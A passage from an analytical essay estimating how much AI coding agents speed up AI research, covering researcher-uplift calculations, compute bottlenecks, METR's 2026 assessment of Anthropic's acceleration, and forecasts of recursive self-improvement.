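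Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Agents were already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, and the later models don't seem much wordier to Kwa. If the first 2.5-fold rise were all padding and none of the later growth were, real output would still have risen 3.2-fold, which implies an uplift of 1.8. But agents could have become wordier as researchers stopped reading their code.

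Agents probably speed up low-stakes coding, such as writing a quick script, more than coding for a large experiment, where a mistake is expensive. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so an eightfold speedup in writing scripts would mean only a twofold speedup in high-stakes coding. The uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much coding was low-stakes before AI. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

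Some of the new code hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include code to diagram all the dependencies between tasks in a project, and code to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Such code is probably worth something, since people choose to spend time on it. If an agent makes writing it 25 times as fast, and an hour spent on it with the agent is worth at least an hour of writing core code by hand, then code that would have taken an hour by hand is worth at least 4% of an hour of core coding. This minimum is very low, and it doesn't hold if people write the code because agents are fun to use.

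Enjoyment has a second drawback, because extra hours of coding leave less time for other work. Suppose a researcher should still spend half the week coding but now spends 65% of it coding. Other work falls to 70% of its old level, so the uplift is $\sqrt{8 \times 0.7}$, or 2.4 instead of 2.8.

| Assumption | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Eight times the code, half of research time spent coding | 2.83 |
| Researchers spend too much time coding, as in the example | 2.37 |
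| Code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.09 |
| Coding took 30% of research time before AI | 1.87 |
| Coding took 30%, and code is 1.83 times as wordy | 1.56 |
| Code is 1.83 times as wordy, and half of what remains is useless | 1.48 |
| Eight times the code, and AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.22 |

The eightfold figure is also an average over contributors, which can hide large differences. If one contributor in ten produced 53 times as much code and the others three times as much, the average would be eight, but the average uplift would be 2.3. Some contributors don't do research, and Kwa notes that the research gain would be smaller if the extra code came mainly from people in other jobs, such as building products for customers.

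Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. If code has become 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, real output has risen about 2.7-fold, and the formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. The formula is less doubtful than the rest of Kwa's argument. An uplift of about 1.5 to 3 seems reasonable for the spring of 2026, and a careful comparison of old and new code at Anthropic could narrow the range a lot.

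### Adding computing power

Faster researchers still need chips to run their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests another Cobb-Douglas function for this step:

$$\text{speed of improvement in AI methods} = L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is researcher uplift and $K$ is the growth in computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes methods improve $2.83^{0.55}$, or 1.77, times as fast. An uplift of about 3.5 doubles the speed.

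Kwa treats that as the point where overall progress would double, but the formula leaves out larger training runs, which account for a third of AI progress by Greenblatt's estimate. On that estimate, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress, which would require an uplift of 5.3.

Greenblatt considers labour weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and they give very different answers.

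| Weight on labour | Improvement in methods at an uplift of 2.83 | Overall progress at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.71 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's conversion from uplift to overall progress appears more cautious than any of these. In April it stated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. If that refers to the fourfold gain in its staff poll, a 40-fold uplift would only double progress, which implies a labour weight of about 0.25. Greenblatt finds this hard to believe, but says Anthropic may have meant only that its poll results would have to reach 40, whatever they measure.

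These calculations count only the help from AI, but Kwa points out that AI companies' computing power is also growing, currently roughly tripling each year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, methods would improve about 5.1 times as fast, though AI's contribution alone would only double the speed. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that improvements become harder to find.

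### Working backwards from faster progress

Cotra instead works backward from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If training runs are growing no faster than before, better methods must account for all the acceleration. Cotra estimates that methods would then have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

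The next step assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. Labour must therefore grow by the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because a company that makes improvements faster also uses up the easy ones sooner.

An invented example shows how much that last step can matter. Suppose each year's worth of ordinary improvements doubles the labour needed for the next year's worth, and that hiring and new chips normally keep up. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, the company has made 1.25 years' worth of improvements, which is 0.75 more than usual. To keep going at that pace, it would need a starting uplift of 6.3 to grow by a factor of $2^{0.75}$, or about 1.7, to 10.5.

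The table shows how the 3.5 in Kwa's note becomes roughly 10 as the assumptions change one at a time.

| What doubles | Weight on labour | Are ideas getting harder to find? | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement in methods | 0.55 | No | 3.5 |
| Overall progress | 0.55 | No | 5.3 |
| Overall progress | 0.5 | No | 6.3 |
| Overall progress | 0.5 | Yes | About 10 |

Most of the gap comes from the definition of progress and from ideas getting harder to find. The two labour weights are close, so they account for relatively little of it.

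Inferring the uplift from the measured pace of progress magnifies any error in that pace. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With equal weights and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, that range corresponds to uplifts from 2.1 to 16. The estimate also depends on how much of the speedup AI caused. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. On Greenblatt's weights, making progress 1.7 times as fast would take an uplift of about 3.7.

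Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 also measure different things. Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026 and assumed that AI did nothing for other work, while Cotra's figure is for the autumn and includes every kind of help. But code alone could hardly explain a tenfold uplift, which would take 100 times as much code in Kwa's formula. If code output had doubled again since the spring, to 16 times its old level, AI would also have to make all the other work 6.25 times as productive, since $\sqrt{16 \times 6.25} = 10$. Agents would have to help a great deal with choosing experiments and interpreting results, where they were weakest according to the companies' own records from earlier in the year. So 10 looks high, unless the models Anthropic was using internally by the autumn were much better at this work.

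### Does computing power cap the gain?

Under Greenblatt's formula, fast enough researchers could speed up progress by any amount without extra chips. Other researchers think experiments are a bottleneck, because past some point new ideas have to wait for chips to test them. This disagreement is again about the elasticity of substitution, this time between labour and computing power. The table shows how many times faster methods improve when experiments get no extra computing power, using Greenblatt's weights and a range of elasticities.

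| Researcher uplift | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1.55 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 3.55 | 4.79 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 12.6 | 35.4 |

The dispute over the elasticity makes only a modest difference at the uplift Kwa estimated, but it determines almost the whole result at an uplift of 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, methods could never improve more than about 2.2 times as fast as before, however good the researchers became, and overall progress could never reach twice its old pace.

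In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most researchers named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit on what abundant AI labour could achieve. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. These are opinions about a situation none of them had experienced, but what happened at OpenAI in August is consistent with them. When the company restricted its Astra model, its researchers quickly found other uses for chips.

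*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the main statistical evidence, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. Each 1% fall in its relative price went with a 2.6% rise in computing power per employee. An elasticity this high means that labour and computing power replace each other easily, so a limited supply of computing power would not cap how much extra labour can speed up research.

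The result reverses if researchers have to test their ideas at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labor and experiments strict complements. More efficient training methods wouldn't help, because they would increase the effective size of the next frontier model by the same proportion.

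Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and had to guess many of the wages and chip types. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

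How much faster coding speeds up research therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. A company that devotes as much computing power to research as to its largest training run can run one experiment at full size, or a thousand at a thousandth of the size. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones, and further research may improve those predictions. If AI can help with that research, it could ease the computing bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu's model leaves out this possibility because it treats the usefulness of small experiments as fixed.

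*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers another argument against a cap, a thought experiment about three companies that each use the same computing power, ten million chip-years. The slow company has a week to use it, the normal one has a year, and the automated one has the equivalent of 50 years and a much larger and more talented staff. The paper argues that if the normal company would make about ten times as much progress as the slow one, the automated company should beat the normal one by at least that factor. Its best guess is a factor of 20.

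The symmetry is less convincing than it looks, because slowing researchers down can hurt progress much more than speeding them up helps. With an elasticity of 0.5, people working at a fiftieth of normal speed would improve methods about 28 times more slowly, but people working 50 times as fast would improve them only 2.2 times as fast. Companies try to buy staff and chips in proportions that leave neither idle, so they would naturally operate near the point where having more of only one stops helping much. A limit just above the speed of today's researchers would therefore be unsurprising.

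The most recent evidence is from inside Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. If AI did double overall progress without extra computing power for experiments, that would rule out an elasticity as low as 0.5 on these weights.

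Experiments may also have received more computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers became faster would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. On Greenblatt's weights, a threefold uplift makes methods improve 1.8 times as fast with no new chips and three times as fast with three times the chips. Even if labour and computing power were strong complements, a company could therefore accelerate quickly if it could buy chips, or take them from other uses, fast enough.

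Some delays have little to do with the number of chips. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, and that nobody has good evidence on how much this slows progress. Companies can keep improving an existing model after its main training instead of waiting for a new one, but it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

Today's level of coding uplift seems unlikely to have hit a hard limit on how much faster coding can speed up research, since progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up a lot. The evidence is much too weak to say whether a 10-fold or 100-fold uplift would reach such a limit.

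### Which of these numbers could sales supply?

| Input | What would measure it | What sales show |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in useful code | Samples of code from before and after agents, judged for length and value | Customers think their own agents are worth the price |
| Coding's share of research time | Researchers' time records from before AI | Nothing |
| Elasticity between coding and other work | Time records from before and after AI | Nothing |
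| Weight of labour against computing power | Research spending on staff, experiments and running agents | Nothing |
| Growth in computing power for experiments | Records of how companies allocate chips | How much money is available for chips |

Two AI companies with the same sales can have very different uplifts. Suppose researchers at both companies produce eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take 30% of research time at one company and 70% at the other, their uplifts are 1.9 and 4.3.

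A company's spending on research would be more informative. Under Cobb-Douglas, an efficient company divides its spending in proportion to the exponents, so one with Greenblatt's weights would spend $55 on labour for every $45 on experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of the company's research that AI performs and how the company allocates computing power, and gives a first set of figures.

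Sales help with the last input, computing power for experiments, because revenue pays for chips. If a company used the money from its coding agents to triple that computing power, methods would improve about 1.6 times as fast on Greenblatt's weights, even if the agents were useless to its own researchers. But serving customers also takes up computing power, since a chip running a customer's agent can't run an experiment.

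## Is AI progress itself speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Researchers can measure how fast the models are improving without studying what staff do with their agents. But a faster pace would not show that agents caused it, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips or finding a better training method. As of November 2026, the most detailed evidence on both the pace and its cause came from inside Anthropic.

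### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, so the assessment depends heavily on data that Anthropic chose to provide.

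METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes it as the judgement of most of the METR staff involved.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models from different years are difficult to compare on a single benchmark, because old models fail almost everything on a hard one and new models pass almost everything on an easy one.

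Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a similar index of maths tests. It assumes that the chance of model $i$ answering question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. When its ability is two units higher and $a_j$ is 1, the chance is 88%. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

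The size of a point is therefore arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the ratio of two growth rates. Comparing the rates this way relies on the assumption that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

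### How firm is the 1.9?

METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate of the acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison less useful when their models are included.

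Unreleased models also matter a lot. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in the pace before or after. That reading is hard to maintain once recent internal models are included. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for one of its Haiku models.

A one-time jump could still account for part of the increase. dprkay replotted METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the scores well. If so, the first year's gain would overstate later growth. Suppose a company used to gain 15 points a year, and now gets a one-off 5 points plus 25 points a year. It gains 30 points in the first year, twice the old rate, but only 25 in the second.

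### The 80% guess and the missing evidence

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, when the faster pace began.

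The reasons behind the 80% are mostly secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other AI developers move faster. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret it, because much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

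Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. One reason to take it seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

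### Anthropic's own verdicts

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, a company that meets it must satisfy two conditions:

1. It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

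The company's public position moved steadily closer to the threshold during 2026.

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| April | AI's contribution falls well short of doubling the pace of progress |
| August, public report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private report | The best estimate is just under 2, and a value above 2 is plausible |
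| Late September | The speedup is at least 1.5 |
| November, securities filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |

METR (2026) had already found, in a May review, that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

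By August, Anthropic was less confident too. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. A saturated test can't show that a model is still below a danger level.

Anthropic stated publicly in August that the speedup was below 2. According to Brinsa, its private report that month said that its estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but also that a speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. That is consistent with the public statement, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

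METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That is reasonable, since an estimate of 1.9 is close to 2 and the second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause. The weak point is the baseline, because if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, as in the first of METR's two explanations for the 1.4, its earlier progress was faster than it appeared and the company is further from the threshold.

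Anthropic's April position was also about AI's own contribution, while its November position was about the threshold, which concerns the overall pace of progress from all causes. At METR's central figures, AI's contribution would be 1.7 and the overall pace 1.9. That difference is too small to explain the move from "well short" to "imminently", so most of the change must come from new models or better evidence.

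### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

Meanwhile, the share of Google's code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International. Some of that code would have helped build models released after the October report, so a benefit might not have shown up yet. Still, the figures are a reason not to infer faster progress from a high share of AI-written code.

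In a November interview, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help a major factor in the lab's progress. This is consistent with the October finding. Suppose improvements are getting harder to find, so that without AI the lab's pace would have dropped from 15 points a year to 10. If AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the lab still gains 15 points a year, and the index rises steadily even though AI is a major factor.

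The interview also came after the report, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement, though, because a company can release the same progress in smaller steps. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which could also explain recent gains. Until Google publishes an updated index, its October measurement is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

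Google's result doesn't refute METR's either. The companies have different models, research methods and indices, and Anthropic may be getting more from AI than Google is. But anyone who claims that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress in general has to explain why Google, a leading lab, didn't find an acceleration when it looked for one.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement in November. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Then they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen after the first stage alone. OpenAI gave the loss as log-perplexity, which by the usual definition is

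$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

OpenAI has tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The second line covers only about nine months.

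A sevenfold change in loss does not mean that progress has become seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives the loss and AECI scores of four OpenAI models, taken from Anthropic's article.

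| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Measuring progress by loss would have missed the gains between some models. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no change in loss, a gain about as large as Anthropic used to make in a year. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

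Recently OpenAI's numbers have diverged in the other direction. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, a 0.028 fall in loss came with a 10-point gain. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would bring about 56 points a year, nearly twice Anthropic's current pace. But capability indices show no matching change in trend. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which would affect tests where they can reason at length. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its main research.

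The break can also be explained without AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then quickly used computing power it had not been able to exploit before.

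The timing supports gw. In late March 2026, after the break, the median OpenAI researcher used only about $14 worth of agent tokens a day. A minority of heavy users, such as the engineers who had already moved to Codex, may have made a difference earlier. But agents were not yet widespread in the research organisation when OpenAI built the first models of the faster period. Agents could have contributed much more to the later models.

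Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their levels. Even the slopes can change if a company alters its training setup or test format.

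### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress has sped up this much before, without help from coding agents. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, almost a year before the first release of Claude Code. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete in 50% of attempts, began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning.

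Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis compared eight growth curves on four measures of AI progress, fitting each curve to early data and testing how well it predicted later models. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Progress was best described by one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI couldn't separate the causes, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and long reasoning within a few months of each other.

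The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The other three measures concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can easily check answers. So the acceleration, even if real, may be limited to tasks that suit reinforcement learning, though WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

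### Did the same boost reach Anthropic later?

The 2024 break suggests a simple alternative to METR's explanation. A November 2026 comment by nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration was mostly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up only once, so the best available model is not improving four times as fast as in 2023. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier.

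Epoch's published scores are consistent with the first half of this argument. OpenAI's scores rose about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4o (May 2024), and about 15 a year from then until GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Anthropic's rose about 11 points a year from Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), and about 14 a year from then until Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). These rates use only the first and last model of each period, and the early scores are very uncertain, but the difference between the companies is large.

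This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The period before October 2025 then contains OpenAI's faster growth, so Anthropic's recent pace stands out less.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. The dispute is about what has kept the pace high since then. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes a middle position, attributing some of the speedup to progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than to more research effort.

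One way to tell whether the recent speed-up comes only from reinforcement learning is to wait and see if it fades. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power, because a method that uses a small share can be expanded with little effect on the total. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total computing power for training by only 9% if it starts at 1% of that total, but by 270% if it starts at 30%. Anthropic's internal scores were still climbing quickly in November 2026, which is slight evidence against a gain from reinforcement learning alone, but the predicted slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

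### Chips, staff, data and benchmarks

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Consistent with this, 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, and often far less. His statement doesn't rule out a few much larger models, which could still account for a one-off jump.

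Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under 50% if Anthropic expanded its computing power for experiments in step with its researchers' speed.

That share depends partly on how credit is assigned. If researchers become 2.5 times as fast and get 2.5 times as many chips for experiments, then with Redwood Research's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiments, methods improve 2.5 times as fast. The faster researchers alone would have raised the speed to $2.5^{0.55}$, or 1.66, which is 44% of the increase. The extra chips alone would have raised it to $2.5^{0.45}$, or 1.51, so taking AI away would remove 66% of the increase. Both percentages are valid, and the second is higher because it includes the part of the gain that requires both inputs. If the company bought the chips because agents had made its researchers faster, AI is also an indirect cause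 of the rest of the increase.

Extra staff could explain an acceleration only if hiring sped up, because the earlier trend already includes steady growth in staff. Cotra assumes Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate. METR reviewed the company's staffing figures, but outsiders don't have a monthly record of its research staff to compare with the capability scores.

Better training data is harder to separate from AI help, because agents can produce it. An agent that writes thousands of programming exercises for reinforcement learning both improves the data and saves labour. If a lab had bought the same exercises from a contractor, the resulting model might be just as good, but the improvement would not be evidence of automated research.

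Progress could look faster than it is if a company trains its models on tasks similar to those in its index, because scores would then rise faster than general ability. Anthropic calculates AECI itself, but nostalgebraist also sees Anthropic's late-2025 break in Epoch's public index, which reduces the concern a little. Public benchmarks still favour tasks with clear answers, and METR warned that messier work may not have sped up as much.

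### Evidence that could separate the causes

Each explanation makes predictions that a company could test with its own records.

| Main cause | What should follow | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Help from AI | Progress speeds up after researchers get better agents | Dates of internal access and of each research improvement |
| Larger training runs | Models of a fixed training size improve no faster than before | Computing power used for every model |
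| More experiments | Progress follows the supply of chips, with or without better agents | Monthly division of chips between training, research and customers |
| Reinforcement learning | Gains fade once it takes a large share of computing power | Reinforcement learning's share for every model |
| Better data | An older model improves a lot when retrained on new data | Results of that retraining |
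| More staff | Progress follows hiring after a delay | Monthly research staff numbers |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Scores rise faster than results on unfamiliar tasks | Outside tests that developers have never seen |

Anthropic gave METR several of these records, including computing power for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so METR had more than the AECI chart to base its 80% on. But others can't repeat the comparison from the published material.

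The timing of capability gains would help show whether AI caused them only if researchers allowed for delays. A model that staff start using in February might help them find a better training method in April, and the first model to use that method might finish training in August. If capability scores jump in the same month that a new agent arrives, the agent's help with research is unlikely to be the cause. The jump may be the new agent's own score, which may be higher because of work that people did long before.

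Tracking individual improvements avoids some of this difficulty. METR's *Notes* include an April 2026 study that classified human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. An August study looked for faster discovery in cybersecurity, maths and algorithms. Public contests are small compared with research at an AI company, but anyone can see who found an improvement and how much it helped. An AI company could keep the same kind of record for its main models, noting whether a person or an agent proposed each change.

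Crediting an agent with an improvement doesn't show that people would have missed it, since they might have found the same change a month later. A stronger test would randomly assign some research teams to use last year's agents for a few months, with the same chips and data as everyone else. The company would lose some progress, and the teams would have to avoid sharing discoveries, because those with old agents could otherwise benefit from what other teams' newer agents found.

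## How much should sales figures move a forecast of recursive self-improvement?

Forecasters have to combine weaker evidence until an AI company randomly withholds new agents from some of its research teams. Revenue is one of the few kinds of evidence that outsiders can follow from month to month. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of how forecasts changed during the year, lists soaring revenue as its first piece of evidence. Formal forecasts have relied on revenue much less.

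### How forecasters use revenue

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then, within a year, becomes far more capable than people. The project's forecasting model estimates when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

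Sales figures were only supporting evidence in the project's April 2026 forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three of the four reasons given concerned METR's time horizons, and the fourth was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. The update cited Claude Code's $2.5 billion run rate as a further sign that agents had become more useful and popular. One of the forecasters also suggested that AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers might work as a signal.

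In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to estimate the date. The one they trust most extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder, so the wait is

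$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

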